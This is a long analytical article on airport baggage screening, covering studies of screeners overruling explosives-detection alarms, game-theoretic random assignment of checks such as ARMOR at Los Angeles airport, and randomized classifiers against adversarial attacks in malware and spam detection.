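Some countries use on-screen alarm resolution for explosives alarms at the checkpoint. The screener sees every image, with a red frame around anything the machine flags as suspicious, and decides whether the bag needs a search. Under the alternative, which researchers call automated decision, every alarm leads to a search whatever the screener thinks. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) says that most countries use automated decision with explosives detection systems for cabin bags.

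As in the hold-baggage formula, M is the share of bombs that the machine flags and O the share of those alarms that people uphold. Let F be the share of the remaining bombs that the screener finds unprompted. If a search always finds the bomb, the share of bombs stopped is

- M × O + (1 − M) × F if the screener decides
- M + (1 − M) × F if every alarm leads to a search and the screener checks the other images

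The machine alone would stop a share M of the bombs. A screener who makes the final decision adds (1 − M) × F to this by finding bombs the machine missed, and subtracts M × (1 − O) by dismissing correct alarms. The better the machine, the harder it is for the screener to improve the result. If the machine flags 95% of bombs and the screener finds half of the rest, the screener makes the result worse by dismissing more than about 2.6% of the correct alarms.

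Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues compared the two arrangements in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (2018). They ran two experiments with screeners from two international airports, and included a condition without automation. Automated decision gave the best detection but produced slightly more false alarms than the other two conditions, though the researchers thought an airport could cope with them.

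The machine's benefit depended on the threat and on the screener. Experienced screeners were already good at finding complete bombs, which have a battery, a detonator and wires as well as an explosive. They had more trouble with bare explosives, which often look like other organic material and which an attacker could combine with the other parts after the checkpoint. Sterchi, one of the researchers, reports in his thesis that the machine improved detection of bare explosives only when screeners could not overrule its alarms, so on-screen alarm resolution, which lets them do so, removed that benefit.

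### Why screeners dismiss correct alarms

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 screeners on a simulated checkpoint task. (Hügli and Huegli are the same person.) The screeners looked for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives, with help from one of three simulated explosives detection systems. CASRA gives the details:

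| Simulated machine | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that were correct | Share of alarms that screeners upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of equipment then in use | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Set to raise fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Switched on for only a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The last two columns are close, which means screeners upheld alarms about as often as alarms were correct, but they didn't always uphold the correct ones. With the first machine, they dismissed about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives. The machine flagged 86% of bombs and explosives, so if it did equally well on bare explosives, its alarms led screeners to only about 43% of them. Researchers call this a cry-wolf effect, in which people who have seen many false alarms start to ignore true ones.

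The screeners upheld correct alarms more often than false ones, most readily for complete bombs, which they could recognise for themselves. They also cleared most of the false alarms, so the first machine's 20% false alarm rate led to about as many unnecessary searches as the 5% rates of the others. This is the practical case for letting screeners decide, because searching a fifth of all bags would bring a busy checkpoint close to a standstill.

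Real checkpoints probably make the cry-wolf effect worse. If p is the share of bags with explosives, and a machine has hit rate H and false alarm rate f, then

share of alarms that are correct = Hp ÷ (Hp + f(1 − p)).

For 30% of the first machine's alarms to be correct, about 9% of the images must have contained explosives. CASRA estimates that screeners at a real checkpoint see simulated explosives in 1% to 2% of images, because of threat image projection and covert tests. At that rate, only 4% to 8% of the same machine's alarms would be correct. If screeners at work also uphold alarms about as often as alarms are correct, they will dismiss far more of them than the volunteers did. The experiment didn't test such low shares, so it can't support a precise estimate of how many more.

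Hügli and colleagues conclude that screeners need clear instructions on how to respond when fewer than half of the alarms are correct. CASRA recommends telling them to send every bag that triggers an alarm for a search. This has become more practical. By 2021, some machines with several viewing angles had hit rates above 80% with false alarm rates below 10%, and airports and manufacturers expected CT scanners to bring false alarm rates below 5%. Simulations suggested that a checkpoint could search 5% of bags without extra staff.

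### Bombs inside electronic devices

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger's 2022 experiment is the clearest case of screeners making a machine's results worse. They tested 100 professional screeners from one airport and analysed the answers of 98. Each screener had up to 15 seconds to judge each of 384 images. In 48 of the images, a laptop or other electrical device contained a gun, a knife or a bomb (16 images of each). The simulated machine flagged 12 of the 16 bombs and 34 of the 336 harmless images.

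One group saw the devices in separate trays and worked without the machine. A second group also saw them in separate trays but had the machine's alarms, and a third had the alarms but saw the devices inside packed bags. The table shows the results for the two groups with the machine. The first two rows are the reported rates, and the others are calculated from them using the formulas above.

| | Devices in separate trays | Devices inside bags |
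|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms that screeners dismissed | 42% | 54% |
| Unflagged bombs that screeners missed | 60% | 82% |
| Bombs stopped when the screener decides | 54% | 39% |
| Bombs stopped if every alarm led to a search | 85% | 80% |
| Harmless images stopped when the screener decides | 9% | 3.5% |
| Harmless images stopped if every alarm led to a search | 18% | 13% |

The machine alone flagged 75% of the bombs, more than either group found. It still helped the screeners, because the group that used it with separate trays found more bombs than the group without it. The combination would therefore look like a success compared with unaided screeners but a failure compared with the machine alone.

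If every alarm had led to a search, the share of bombs stopped would have risen by 31 to 41 percentage points, and the share of harmless images sent for a search would have risen by about nine. An airport may find the extra searches expensive, particularly since real bombs are so rare. But most of the loss in detection came from screeners overruling the machine, and a change of procedure could prevent that without retraining anyone or improving the software.

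The rates for unflagged bombs are harder to interpret. Huegli and colleagues say that screeners missed most of these bombs because they relied too much on the absence of an alarm from the machine. That may be right, but the bombs were also very hard to recognise, since the devices hid the parts that screeners learn to look for. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how often unaided screeners missed the same four bombs. The experiment had no unaided group for devices inside bags, so the 82% could reflect the difficulty of the images as much as trust in the machine.

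### When screeners find what the machine missed

Results were much better in an experiment where screeners could recognise the bombs. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues tested 112 professional screeners and analysed the answers of 99 in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (2025). (The paper's highlights give the number as 115.) Each screener judged 534 images of cabin bags, of which 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. The machine again flagged 75% of the bombs, but this time screeners and machine together found 90% to 93%.

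The screeners must therefore have found many bombs without help. Even if they had upheld every correct alarm, they would have had to find 60% of the bombs the machine missed to reach a total of 90%. Participants in the 2022 experiment found at most 40%. The difference is probably due to what people could see. In 2025 the bombs were not inside electronic devices, so a trained screener could look for a detonator and wires while the machine looked for explosive material. Two checks are less likely to fail on the same bag when they use different evidence.

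The 2025 experiment mainly tested what happens when the machine raises an alarm in the wrong place. An explosives detection system may put its red frame around a harmless object in a bag that contains a knife elsewhere. One group of screeners saw all 32 wrong alarms in harmless bags. A second group saw them all in bags that contained a gun or a knife, but with the frame around another object. A third group saw an even mix of the two.

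Screeners in the two groups with misplaced alarms missed more knives, by about 8 percentage points. This may understate the effect on an individual bag, because at most half of the knives came with a misplaced alarm. If all the extra misses in the second group involved those knives, the effect on them would be about twice as large. Guns, which are easier to recognise, showed no comparable pattern. The group with only misplaced alarms did not find significantly fewer guns than the group with none. Screeners may have missed the knives because they judged the framed object harmless and stopped searching.

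The same problem appears in radiology. Huegli and colleagues cite studies in which software helped radiologists when it marked a cancer correctly, but helped less when it marked the wrong place. In a 2005 baggage experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan, students missed most of the knives when the software pointed elsewhere. Those images were greyscale, whereas the 2025 experiment used the colours that screeners see at work, which may have helped them. But 24% of the 2025 images contained a threat, and the researchers expect misplaced alarms to do more harm at real checkpoints, where threats are much rarer.

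Both the 2022 and the 2025 papers recommend searching every bag that sets off the explosives alarm. The 2025 paper adds that screeners should keep inspecting images for guns, knives and bombs, because the machine misses some bombs that people can see. CASRA gives the same advice. The experiments support taking away screeners' power to dismiss an explosives alarm, but supporters of automation could easily misread the results as a case for showing screeners only the images of bags that raise one.

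### Does a better machine leave the person anything to do?

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, varied the quality of the machine. The participants were 18 graduate students who looked for guns, knives, scissors and cutters in simulated subway screening. The machine gave correct advice on 70%, 80% or 90% of the images, with six students at each level. Zhou measured sensitivity as

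d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

which rises when a person or machine gets better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones, and not merely when it flags more of them.

When the machine was right 70% of the time and gave only a "danger" or "safe" message, student and machine together had a sensitivity about 70% higher than the machine alone. The advantage fell to 41% and then 11% as the machine improved. When the message also had two intermediate levels of confidence, students paired with the best machine had a lower sensitivity than the machine alone (1.87 against 2.56). The extra information about the machine's confidence apparently led them to overrule it more often when it was right.

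Six students per level is a very small sample, and none of them was a trained screener. Zhou also excluded one participant for being less accurate than the machine. That may have been reasonable if the participant had misunderstood the task, but it removed results that would have made the human contribution look smaller.

The students also tried a third arrangement, in which the computer hid every image it classified as safe. Zhou calls this automated decision, but other researchers and the screening trade call it alarm-only viewing, and it differs from the automated decision in the Swiss experiments. The students who worked with the 70% machine found it unacceptable. Those with the 90% machine gave this arrangement the highest trust ratings of the three, although only one of the differences was statistically significant. They based their trust on experience with the machine and on its overall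 accuracy, which Zhou had told them beforehand. They would not have learned from either if there was a kind of bag that the machine always missed.

### Can training fix the combination?

Screeners who knew what the software tends to miss could look harder for it, but this seems difficult to teach. Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025), in *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*, gave 33 screeners either basic or detailed information about software that detects prohibited items. They then showed the screeners images with correct and incorrect suggestions from the software and asked them to explain the suggestions. Those given detailed information knew more facts about the software but were no better at explaining its suggestions and did not trust it more. The researchers suggest discussing examples or letting screeners practise with the software, which has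 shown promise with other AI systems.

Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger (2018), in *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage*, concluded that a fixed protocol for resolving alarms could improve screeners' detection with three-dimensional images. Such a protocol could raise O, but it wouldn't help with hold bags the machine has cleared.

Nearly all the research with professional screeners concerns alarms for explosives. Alarms from software that recognises weapons might cause less trouble, since a screener can often see whether the framed object is a knife. CASRA has run an eye-tracking experiment on this software to test how much a correct frame improves detection, whether screeners do worse when the software misses a threat, and whether they concentrate less when it is running. The second and third questions are central to the case for keeping people, but CASRA doesn't seem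 to have published the answers yet.

### An attacker who studies both

None of these experiments included an attacker who had studied how the screener and machine worked together. The researchers chose the images in advance, and no participant could repack a bag after seeing what the machine or the screener had missed. In the 2022 and 2025 experiments, experts placed the machine's alarms by hand and decided which bombs it would miss, so the results don't show whether real software and screeners tend to fail on the same bags.

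The average can mislead about the person's value just as it does about the machine's. Suppose the screeners in the invented example behaved like those who saw devices in separate trays, upholding 58% of correct alarms and finding 40% of the weapons that the machine missed:

| Invented miss rates with 2022 screener behaviour | Ordinary packing | Special packing |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 2% | 90% |
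| Screener decides on every image | 42% | 58% |
| Every alarm leads to a search, and the screener checks the other images | 1.2% | 54% |

On a test set of almost entirely ordinary packings, giving the screener the last word looks very harmful, because it raises the miss rate from about 3% to 42%. Against an informed attacker it helps, cutting the attacker's chance of success from 90% to 58%. The third arrangement beats the other two on both kinds of packing. However, these figures combine invented miss rates with behaviour from one experiment on a different threat, and the 40% detection rate may be wrong for packings designed to fool software. If people found only 10% of them, the third arrangement would still let 81% through.

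Where screeners resolve alarms on screen, an attacker could also pack a harmless object that sets off the explosives alarm, hoping the red frame will draw attention away from a knife. Schneier's smuggler similarly packs extra metal to distract the screener, but doesn't rely on an alarm. Triggering the explosives alarm would backfire at an airport that searches every bag that sets it off. EU law requires such a search on lanes with prohibited-items software, but it lets screeners use their judgement on that software's own alarms.

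Researchers could measure the missing quantity fairly directly. A team of testers would first find ways of packing prohibited items that the software repeatedly misses. Professional screeners would then look at images of those bags, mixed with many harmless ones. Half of the screeners would work with the software running and half without it. The miss rate of those working without it would show whether people share the software's weak spot, and the difference between the groups would show how much the lack of an alarm adds to the miss rate. In a harder version, the testers would also see the screeners' answers and repack the bags in response.

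## Assigning checks at random: the game theory and its use at airports

An airport that can't afford to have both a person and a machine check every bag can assign each bag to one or the other at random. An attacker may know that a screener views nine bags in ten, but not whether a screener will view his. Police at Los Angeles airport have chosen their road checkpoints and dog patrols in a similar way since 2007. For bags, though, random assignment helps only a little in the invented example, and only if the airport keeps most of its screeners.

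### Committing to probabilities

Game theorists treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds after seeing the move. The airport moves first by committing to a mixed strategy, a rule that picks among actions at random with set probabilities. The attacker learns the probabilities before deciding how to pack, but he can't predict which action the airport will take for any single bag. *Game Theory for Security*, by Tambe, Jain and colleagues, argues that this order of play suits security work because a defender has to protect the same places all the time, while an attacker can watch, learn the routine and plan. The assumption is also cautious, since a rule that works against somebody who knows it doesn't depend on secrecy.

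The invented example is small enough to solve by hand. The machine misses 2% of ordinary packings and 90% of special ones, and the human misses 30% and 20%. Let p be the chance that a bag goes to the human. Otherwise the machine checks it alone. The attacker then succeeds with probability

- ordinary packing: 0.30p + 0.02(1 − p) = 0.02 + 0.28p
- special packing: 0.20p + 0.90(1 − p) = 0.90 − 0.70p

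He knows p, so he picks whichever is larger. Sending more bags to the human makes special packing less attractive and ordinary packing more attractive, and the airport does best when the two are equally attractive. That happens at p = 0.88 ÷ 0.98, or about 90%.

| Share of bags sent to the human | Ordinary packing succeeds | Special packing succeeds | Informed attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
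| 0% | 2% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 16% | 55% | 55% |
| 80% | 24.4% | 34% | 34% |
| 89.8% | 27.1% | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| 95% | 28.6% | 23.5% | 28.6% |
| 100% | 30% | 20% | 30% |

The best mix lowers the attacker's chance of success from 30% to 27.1% and frees a tenth of the screeners' time. The improvement is small because a specially packed bag has a 90% chance of getting past the machine. It is also easy to lose, because if the human's share of bags falls below about 86%, the attacker does better than he would against the human alone. An airport that cut the share to 80% to save money would be less safe than if humans checked every bag.

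At the best mix, both ways of packing succeed equally often, so the attacker gains nothing from knowing about the machine's weak spot. The average miss rate is therefore 27.1% whatever the proportions of the two packings in the test set. On the original test set, where 99% of the packings are ordinary, that is more than nine times the machine's 2.9%, so an airport that judged its procedures by average miss rate on that set would never choose this mix.

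Write m for the machine's miss rates and h for the human's, with o for ordinary packing and s for special. The best share for the human is then

(m_s − m_o) ÷ [(m_s − m_o) + (h_o − h_s)],

provided that the human does better than the machine on special packings and worse on ordinary ones, and finds ordinary packings the harder of the two. If the human missed 30% of special packings as well, the formula would give 100%, and the airport would do best to leave the machine out.

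The airport also has to draw separately for each bag. If it drew once each morning and used the human or the machine all day, a single specially packed bag would still get through 27.1% of the time. But a plot that needs four such bags to get through would succeed about 6.8% of the time, against 0.5% with a separate draw for each bag. This is because all four bags would go to the machine on one day in ten. An attacker who could see which was in use would wait for a day when the machine was screening.

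### Rechecking a random share of cleared bags

A more natural arrangement for an airport that already owns the machine is to let it see every bag and have people recheck a random share r of those it clears. If the two err independently, the special packing gets through when the machine misses it and either nobody rechecks the bag or the person misses it too:

0.90 × [(1 − r) + 0.20r] = 0.90(1 − 0.8r).

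The share of bags rechecked, r, has to reach 83% to bring the attacker's chance of success down to 30%, the same as under human-only screening. Rechecking only one bag in ten leaves the attacker with a nearly 83% chance of success.

| Share of cleared bags that people recheck | One special packing succeeds | All four bags of a plot succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 66% |
| 10% | 83% | 47% |
| 20% | 76% | 33% |
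| 50% | 54% | 8.5% |
| 83% | 30% | 0.8% |
| 100% | 18% | 0.1% |

Rechecking works better against plots that need several bags, because each bag has its own chance of being rechecked. Rechecking one cleared bag in five halves the chances of the four-bag plot. It also lets the airport discover a weak spot that would otherwise go unnoticed. With r at 10%, each weapon that the machine clears has an 8% chance of being found, so the airport will more likely than not have found at least one by the ninth such weapon. That is poor protection against the first bomb, but it is useful against smugglers who use the same trick every week.

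Rechecking bags adds searches. If the machine and the human each flag 5% of harmless bags, rechecking 83% of cleared bags raises the share of harmless bags flagged from 5% to about 9%. Assigning each bag to only one of them keeps the share at 5%.

The calculation also assumes that screeners look at a recheck as carefully as at any other bag. If they missed half of the special packings because they knew the machine had cleared the bag, the attacker's chance would never fall below 45%, and no amount of rechecking would match human-only screening. The airport could avoid this by mixing cleared images with those that raised an alarm and not telling screeners at first which were which.

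### When an attack doesn't pay

Screening can also work by persuading people not to try. Suppose an attack succeeds with chance s, and the attacker gains V if it does and loses C if screeners catch him. His expected gain is

sV − (1 − s)C,

which is negative when

s < C ÷ (V + C).

If he values success and fears arrest equally, the threshold is 50%. If success is worth nine times as much to him as arrest would cost, it is 10%. Put the other way round, a given chance of success deters everybody whose V is less than (1 − s)/s times C:

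| Arrangement in the invented example | Informed attacker's success | Deters attackers whose gain is below |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 90% | 0.11 times their loss |
| Human alone | 30% | 2.3 times their loss |
| Each bag to one of them at random, 90% to the human | 27.1% | 2.7 times their loss |
| Both check every bag and either can stop it | 18% | 4.6 times their loss |

The lone attacker in Martonosi and Barnett's example, who won't attack with less than a 25% chance of success, behaves as if success were worth three times his loss. He would attack under any arrangement in the table except the last. Rechecking 14% of the cleared bags would deter an attacker whose loss is four times his gain. An attacker whose gain equals his loss would attack unless people rechecked at least 56%.

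Nobody can measure V and C for a terrorist, and C may seem close to zero for one who expects to die. But if he is caught, his organisation loses a trained member and the element of surprise, and perhaps the rest of its network if he is alive to answer questions, so its loss may be larger than his. Deterrence also works only on people who know the odds of being caught or overestimate them. An attacker who wrongly believes his method is sure to work isn't deterred, however good the screening is. As Schneier pointed out, an attacker deterred from the airport may also choose a different target.

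Researchers have disagreed about what an attacker gets if he is caught. In the model of Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, he gets the reward whether or not he is caught, but incurs a penalty if he is. This suits malware in an app store, which may earn its owner money for weeks before anyone removes it, but not a bomb that never reaches the aircraft. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, call the assumption unreasonable for bank fraud and let the payoffs for detected and undetected attacks vary independently. They also allow for a defender who doesn't know which of several kinds of attacker he faces.

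Both papers conclude that the defender has to randomise and that he can do so simply. He gives every possible input a detection probability based on how much an attacker could gain from it. For each arrival, he draws a random number between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm if the number is no higher than the input's probability. By the deterrence condition above, a weapon needs a detection probability of at least V/(V + C). If a bomb is worth nine times the loss from arrest and a knife is worth the same as that loss, the bomb needs at least 90% and the knife at least 50%. But in baggage screening the rule can use only what the scanner and software measure, so a bag packed to exploit their weak spot looks harmless and gets a low detection probability.

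### Threat screening games

The invented example has one kind of bag and two checks. A real checkpoint has thousands of passengers an hour, several kinds of equipment with limited capacity, and flights that differ in how attractive they are to an attacker. Brown, Sinha and colleagues (2016), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, call this problem a threat screening game. They developed the model with the TSA for a programme called DARMS, which would tailor each passenger's screening to their risk level and flight.

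The model works as follows:

1. The screener sorts passengers into categories, such as high-risk passengers on a particular flight.
2. He lists the possible combinations of equipment, how many people each type of equipment can process in an hour, and how likely each combination is to detect each method of attack.
3. He chooses what share of each category to send through each combination, without exceeding any machine's capacity.
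4. The attacker sees those shares and chooses an hour, a category to travel in and a method. He can't choose everything, because the TSA assigns his risk level.

The chance of catching an attacker who uses method m in category c is then

x = Σ E(t, m) × n(c, t) ÷ N(c), summed over the combinations t,

where E is the detection rate of the combination, n the expected number of people from the category who go through it, and N the size of the category. The screener picks the n that make his worst case as good as possible.

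A small example with made-up figures shows what this achieves. Two flights carry 100 passengers each, and an attack on flight A would do three times as much harm as one on flight B. A detailed check catches 90% of attackers but can take only 100 of the 200 passengers, and the others get a basic check that catches 50%. If the airport gives half of each flight the detailed check, it catches 70% of attackers on either, and an attacker chooses flight A for an expected harm of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. If it sends a share a of flight A's passengers to the detailed check and 1 − a of flight B's, the expected harms are

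- flight A: 3 × (0.5 − 0.4a)
- flight B: 0.5 − 0.4(1 − a)

Both equal 0.45 when a = 87.5%. With the same equipment, the airport has halved the harm an informed attacker can expect to do. Most passengers on flight B get only the basic check, but the attacker has no reason to prefer that flight.

The solution includes 87.5 passengers from flight A, an average the airport can reach by switching at random between 87 and 88. When several combinations need the same machines, there may be no set of whole-number plans that averages out to the fractional solution. Brown and colleagues prove that finding the best plan is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Their algorithm starts from the fractional solution and divides up the machines' capacities until it finds plans that the checkpoint could carry out.

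They tested it only on computer-generated games. Each result averages 30 games, typically with five risk levels, five types of equipment, ten combinations and three methods of attack, and with the harm from a successful attack drawn at random between 1 and 10. The algorithm matched the theoretical upper limit in these games and ran far faster than the earlier method. Sorting passengers by both risk and flight gave better results than sorting by risk alone or treating everyone alike. It could not have done worse, because a screener with more categories can always treat them all the same. The tests are good evidence that a computer can solve the game, but they don't show that any checkpoint caught more weapons.

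The model also assumes that the detection rates are known, and each rate is an average for a broad method, such as carrying non-metallic explosives on the body. If a particular way of packing makes explosives harder to detect, the model can assign checks to compensate only if someone has already listed it as a separate method.

In a newer model, from McCann and Dahan's *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources*, a smuggler hides items of different value in several places, and an inspector sends scanners, dogs and officers to those places at random. Each side is unsure what the other has. The equilibrium strategies don't depend on how good the inspector's equipment is, so he gains nothing by hiding its detection rates. But the model assumes that a scanner detects every item with the same probability, so knowing that probability doesn't help a smuggler choose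 what to bring. If a scanner instead caught 98% of ordinary packings and 10% of special ones, knowing this would help him a great deal, and the result doesn't cover that kind of secret.

McCann and Dahan also estimated the value of better intelligence about drug shipments, using United Nations seizure records and container traffic at US ports. In their model, removing uncertainty about the shipments raised the value of intercepted drugs by up to $20 million a year in California and $7 million in Florida. This suggests that random checks work better when inspectors have some idea of where to look.

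### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

The best-known use of these games at an airport is for scheduling police checkpoints and dog patrols rather than X-ray screening. Milind Tambe, who led the research, told Airport Technology in *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport* that police didn't have enough officers to staff checkpoints on all six roads into Los Angeles airport at all times. They also had too few bomb-sniffing dogs for its eight terminals. Since August 2007, a program called ARMOR has drawn up random schedules for both.

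ARMOR models each kind of attacker by what he would gain or lose by attacking each target, and the police by what they would lose. It then computes the probabilities of checking each road that work best for the police, assuming the attacker knows those probabilities. Checking all the roads with equal probability would usually be wrong, because the targets differ in value. A strict rotation would be worse, since anyone who watched for a while could predict it. Tambe and colleagues add that people are bad at inventing unpredictable schedules themselves.

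They give a small example of such a game. At either of two targets, an attacker gains 1 if nobody is guarding it and loses 1 if somebody is. The defender scores 10 if he is guarding target A when the attack comes and 0 if he isn't. At target B he scores 0 if he is there and −10 if he isn't. Suppose he has one patrol:

- If he always guards A, the attacker goes to B and the defender scores −10.
- If he always guards B, the attacker goes to A and the defender scores 0.
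- If he guards A slightly less than half the time and B the rest, the attacker still prefers A. But now the patrol is there on nearly half of the occasions, and the defender scores almost 5 on average.

In the last case the attacker's expected gain is barely above zero. With V and C both equal to 1, the deterrence threshold is a 50% chance of success, and his chance is just above that. With slightly more guarding at both targets, he would do better not to attack.

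No one knows how much safer ARMOR has made the airport. Tambe and colleagues report how long it has been in use, but don't compare attacks, arrests or weapons found with and without it. Such a comparison would hardly be possible, because attacks on any one airport are so rare that years without one prove nothing. They describe a later system, PROTECT, as the first whose evaluation provided real-world data. PROTECT has scheduled US Coast Guard patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011. Its evaluators compared its schedules with schedules drawn up by people and had a team of mock attackers analyse them. That is closer to what an airport would want to know, though a mock attacker's analysis of a schedule is a weaker test than an attempt to beat it.

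Fare dodging would be a better test of the theory, because it happens every day. The same researchers designed random ticket inspections for the Los Angeles Metro, where one estimate put the losses from fare evasion at $5.6 million a year. The sheriff's department was testing the schedules by measuring how much revenue they recovered. If random inspections change how passengers behave, that would be some evidence that people respond to probabilities as the models assume.

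The TSA tried a related program, GUARDS, at an undisclosed airport to help distribute officers among security activities that the agency can't run all the time. Tambe and colleagues treat passenger screening as fixed, because every passenger goes through it. ARMOR and GUARDS therefore allocate only the checks added to this basic screening. Neither program has tested choosing at random between a person and a machine for the basic screening itself.

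Human judgement can also spoil a random schedule. ARMOR lets the police force or forbid a checkpoint, for instance when the state governor is flying. Each exception may be sensible, but Tambe and colleagues warn that such constraints can lead to poor schedules, partly because users don't know how much harm they do. A supervisor would weaken random bag checks in the same way by sending every bag to the machine whenever the queue grew long, because an attacker could then be sure of facing the machine by travelling at a busy time.

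### Choosing among programs at random

An airport could also keep several detection programs and choose one at random for each bag. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, studied this choice for two programs. Their first model has a targeted attack, in which the attacker designs an input that is certain to fool one of them. If the operator happens to use the other, the attack still works unless the two disagree. Let Δ be the share of inputs on which they disagree, and p the chance that the operator uses the first. The attacker succeeds with probability

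- against the first program: p + (1 − p)(1 − Δ) = 1 − Δ + pΔ
- against the second program: (1 − p) + p(1 − Δ) = 1 − pΔ

The two are equal at p = ½, so the operator should toss a fair coin even if one program has a much lower ordinary error rate than the other. The attacker then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2.

Two programs that each err on 2% of ordinary inputs can disagree on at most 4% of them, so the attacker gets through at least 98% of the time. More accurate programs agree more often, so choosing between them at random gives less protection. Vorobeychik and Li take this as a sign that accuracy on current data can conflict with resistance to future attacks, not as a reason to use bad programs. Their figure assumes the programs are no more likely to disagree about an attacker's input than about an ordinary one, which is probably too pessimistic for programs that work in different ways.

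The invented example gave 90% to the human instead of 50% because the machine is easier to beat. The machine's worst miss rate is 90%, compared with 30% for the human. Vorobeychik and Li assume that an attacker can always fool whichever program he targets, so there is no reason to favour either.

They reach the opposite conclusion about indiscriminate attacks, where the attacker can't pick a particular input to exploit. Being unpredictable doesn't help then, so the operator should usually use the program with the lower error rate every time.

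The invented example has a similar switch. Suppose a share q of attackers are informed and the rest pack as in the test set. If q is below about 28%, the airport lets the fewest attackers through by giving every bag to the machine. Above that, it does best with the mix that gives 90% of bags to the human. A compromise such as an even split is not the best choice for any q, even if the airport isn't sure which kind of attacker it faces.

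### Evidence from malware, spam and photographs

Malware detection provides the closest thing to a large test of choosing detection tools at random. Companies can buy many antivirus programs but can't afford to run them all. In *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection*, MacQueen, Bombardieri and colleagues (2021) used scans by 86 tools, none of which detected more than 84% of the vulnerabilities in the files. They estimated how often each tool catches attacks on each known software vulnerability. They then calculated the defender's expected score against an attacker who knows how likely each tool is to be used and targets the most advantageous vulnerability. The score combines the damage from missed attacks and false alarms, and a perfect score is 0.

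| Tools the company can run at once | Best fixed choice | Best random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.528 | −2.341 |
| 2 | −2.601 | −2.270 |
| 3 | −2.599 | −2.269 |
| 4 | −2.591 | −2.269 |

When only one tool was used at a time, choosing it at random cut the expected loss by a third. A single tool chosen at random also did better than four fixed ones, which would matter to an airport that has to pay for every extra check. Under the best probabilities, one of the 86 tools was used 62.5% of the time, five others shared the rest, and 80 were never used. Choosing evenly among all the tools did worse.

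The study used a modelled attacker that could only choose among vulnerabilities, whereas a real one would also rewrite files to get past the tools. Only 3,515 of more than 30,000 files had the needed labels, and the researchers had to take the false alarm rates from a different collection. Random choice still came out best when they varied the weights on costs and false alarms, so the ranking seems fairly robust within the model, though the size of the benefit is less certain.

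Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, let both the attacker and the detection program randomise. In tests on spam, malicious PDF files and handwritten digits, their randomised programs balanced detection and false alarms better than fixed programs built to resist attack, even when the attacks differed from those the researchers had planned for. They explain that an attacker who doesn't know exactly which program he faces has to change his message more to have the same chance of getting through. A smuggler in that position might need more or larger adversarial objects, which would be harder to keep in place and easier for a person to notice. Nobody seems to have tried this with luggage.

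Early claims for random classifiers of photographs were stronger than later evidence supports. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues argued in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) that for any fixed classifier there is a random one that does better. Their random classifier got 55% of small photographs right under attack, compared with 42% for one with adversarial training. Dbouk and Shanbhag report in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) that classifiers that choose at random among several models had since proved more vulnerable than their designers claimed. Part of the problem is that a test means little unless the attack is adapted to the randomness, and the attacks in early tests may not have been adapted enough.

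### Shared weaknesses and cheap retries

Choosing checks at random doesn't help against an input that every check misses. Vorobeychik and Li note that an attacker who knows both programs can look for such an input, which would succeed every time however likely each program is to be chosen, but that it isn't clear how hard one would be to find. An earlier study found that 16 of the antivirus tools were closely related, including six that gave nearly identical answers on 98% of files. An airport that switched at random among six scanners as similar as those would gain almost nothing.

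Attackers can also learn about a random system by observing its answers. Vorobeychik and Li prove that if a defender can train a program from examples, an attacker who sees enough of its answers can train a close copy. If the operator switches at random between two programs, the copy is wrong on at least a share Δ × min(p, 1 − p) of the answers, where Δ is the share of inputs on which the programs disagree and p is the probability of using the first program. In their spam experiments, this protection faded as the programs were trained on more data, because their answers converged.

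A more basic weakness of random checks is that an attacker can keep trying. At the best mix in the invented example, a single attempt succeeds 27.1% of the time, but at least one of five attempts succeeds 79% of the time. Random choice can even make things worse against an attacker who can try many times, such as a spammer, who can send thousands of copies of a message for almost nothing. A fixed program that detects the message will stop every copy, but a system that switches at random between that program and one that misses the message will let about half the copies through.

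A group may lose a member each time an attempt fails at a checkpoint. The deterrence condition already includes this, because the group faces the same decision before every attempt, with C as the loss of one more person. If the group regards its members as expendable, C is small, and even a small chance of success makes another attempt worthwhile. Random checks also won't stop a passenger for long if he only risks having a pocket knife confiscated, because he loses very little and can try again the next week.

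### Could a fixed rule do as well?

The case for randomness is weaker when the operator can combine programs instead of choosing among them. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) shows that for many common kinds of random classifier, a fixed one does at least as well if the designer can choose from a wider family of rules. The paper describes that family for classifiers that pick a model at random and for those that add random noise. This is consistent with the malware results, because a company that can run only one tool at a time can't use a rule that needs answers from several.

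*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes how to make such a fixed rule. The operator makes the random choices once, in advance, to produce a set of fixed programs, and then takes their majority vote on every input. Suppose a random program catches a certain packing 73% of the time. If the operator draws 11 versions, the chance that most of them catch that packing is about 95%. An attacker who knows all 11 can still search for a packing that fools six, so the operator needs enough versions to cover every attack he might try. That number grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks, so going from a thousand attacks to a million roughly doubles it. The vote doesn't help with a packing that the random program misses more than half the time.

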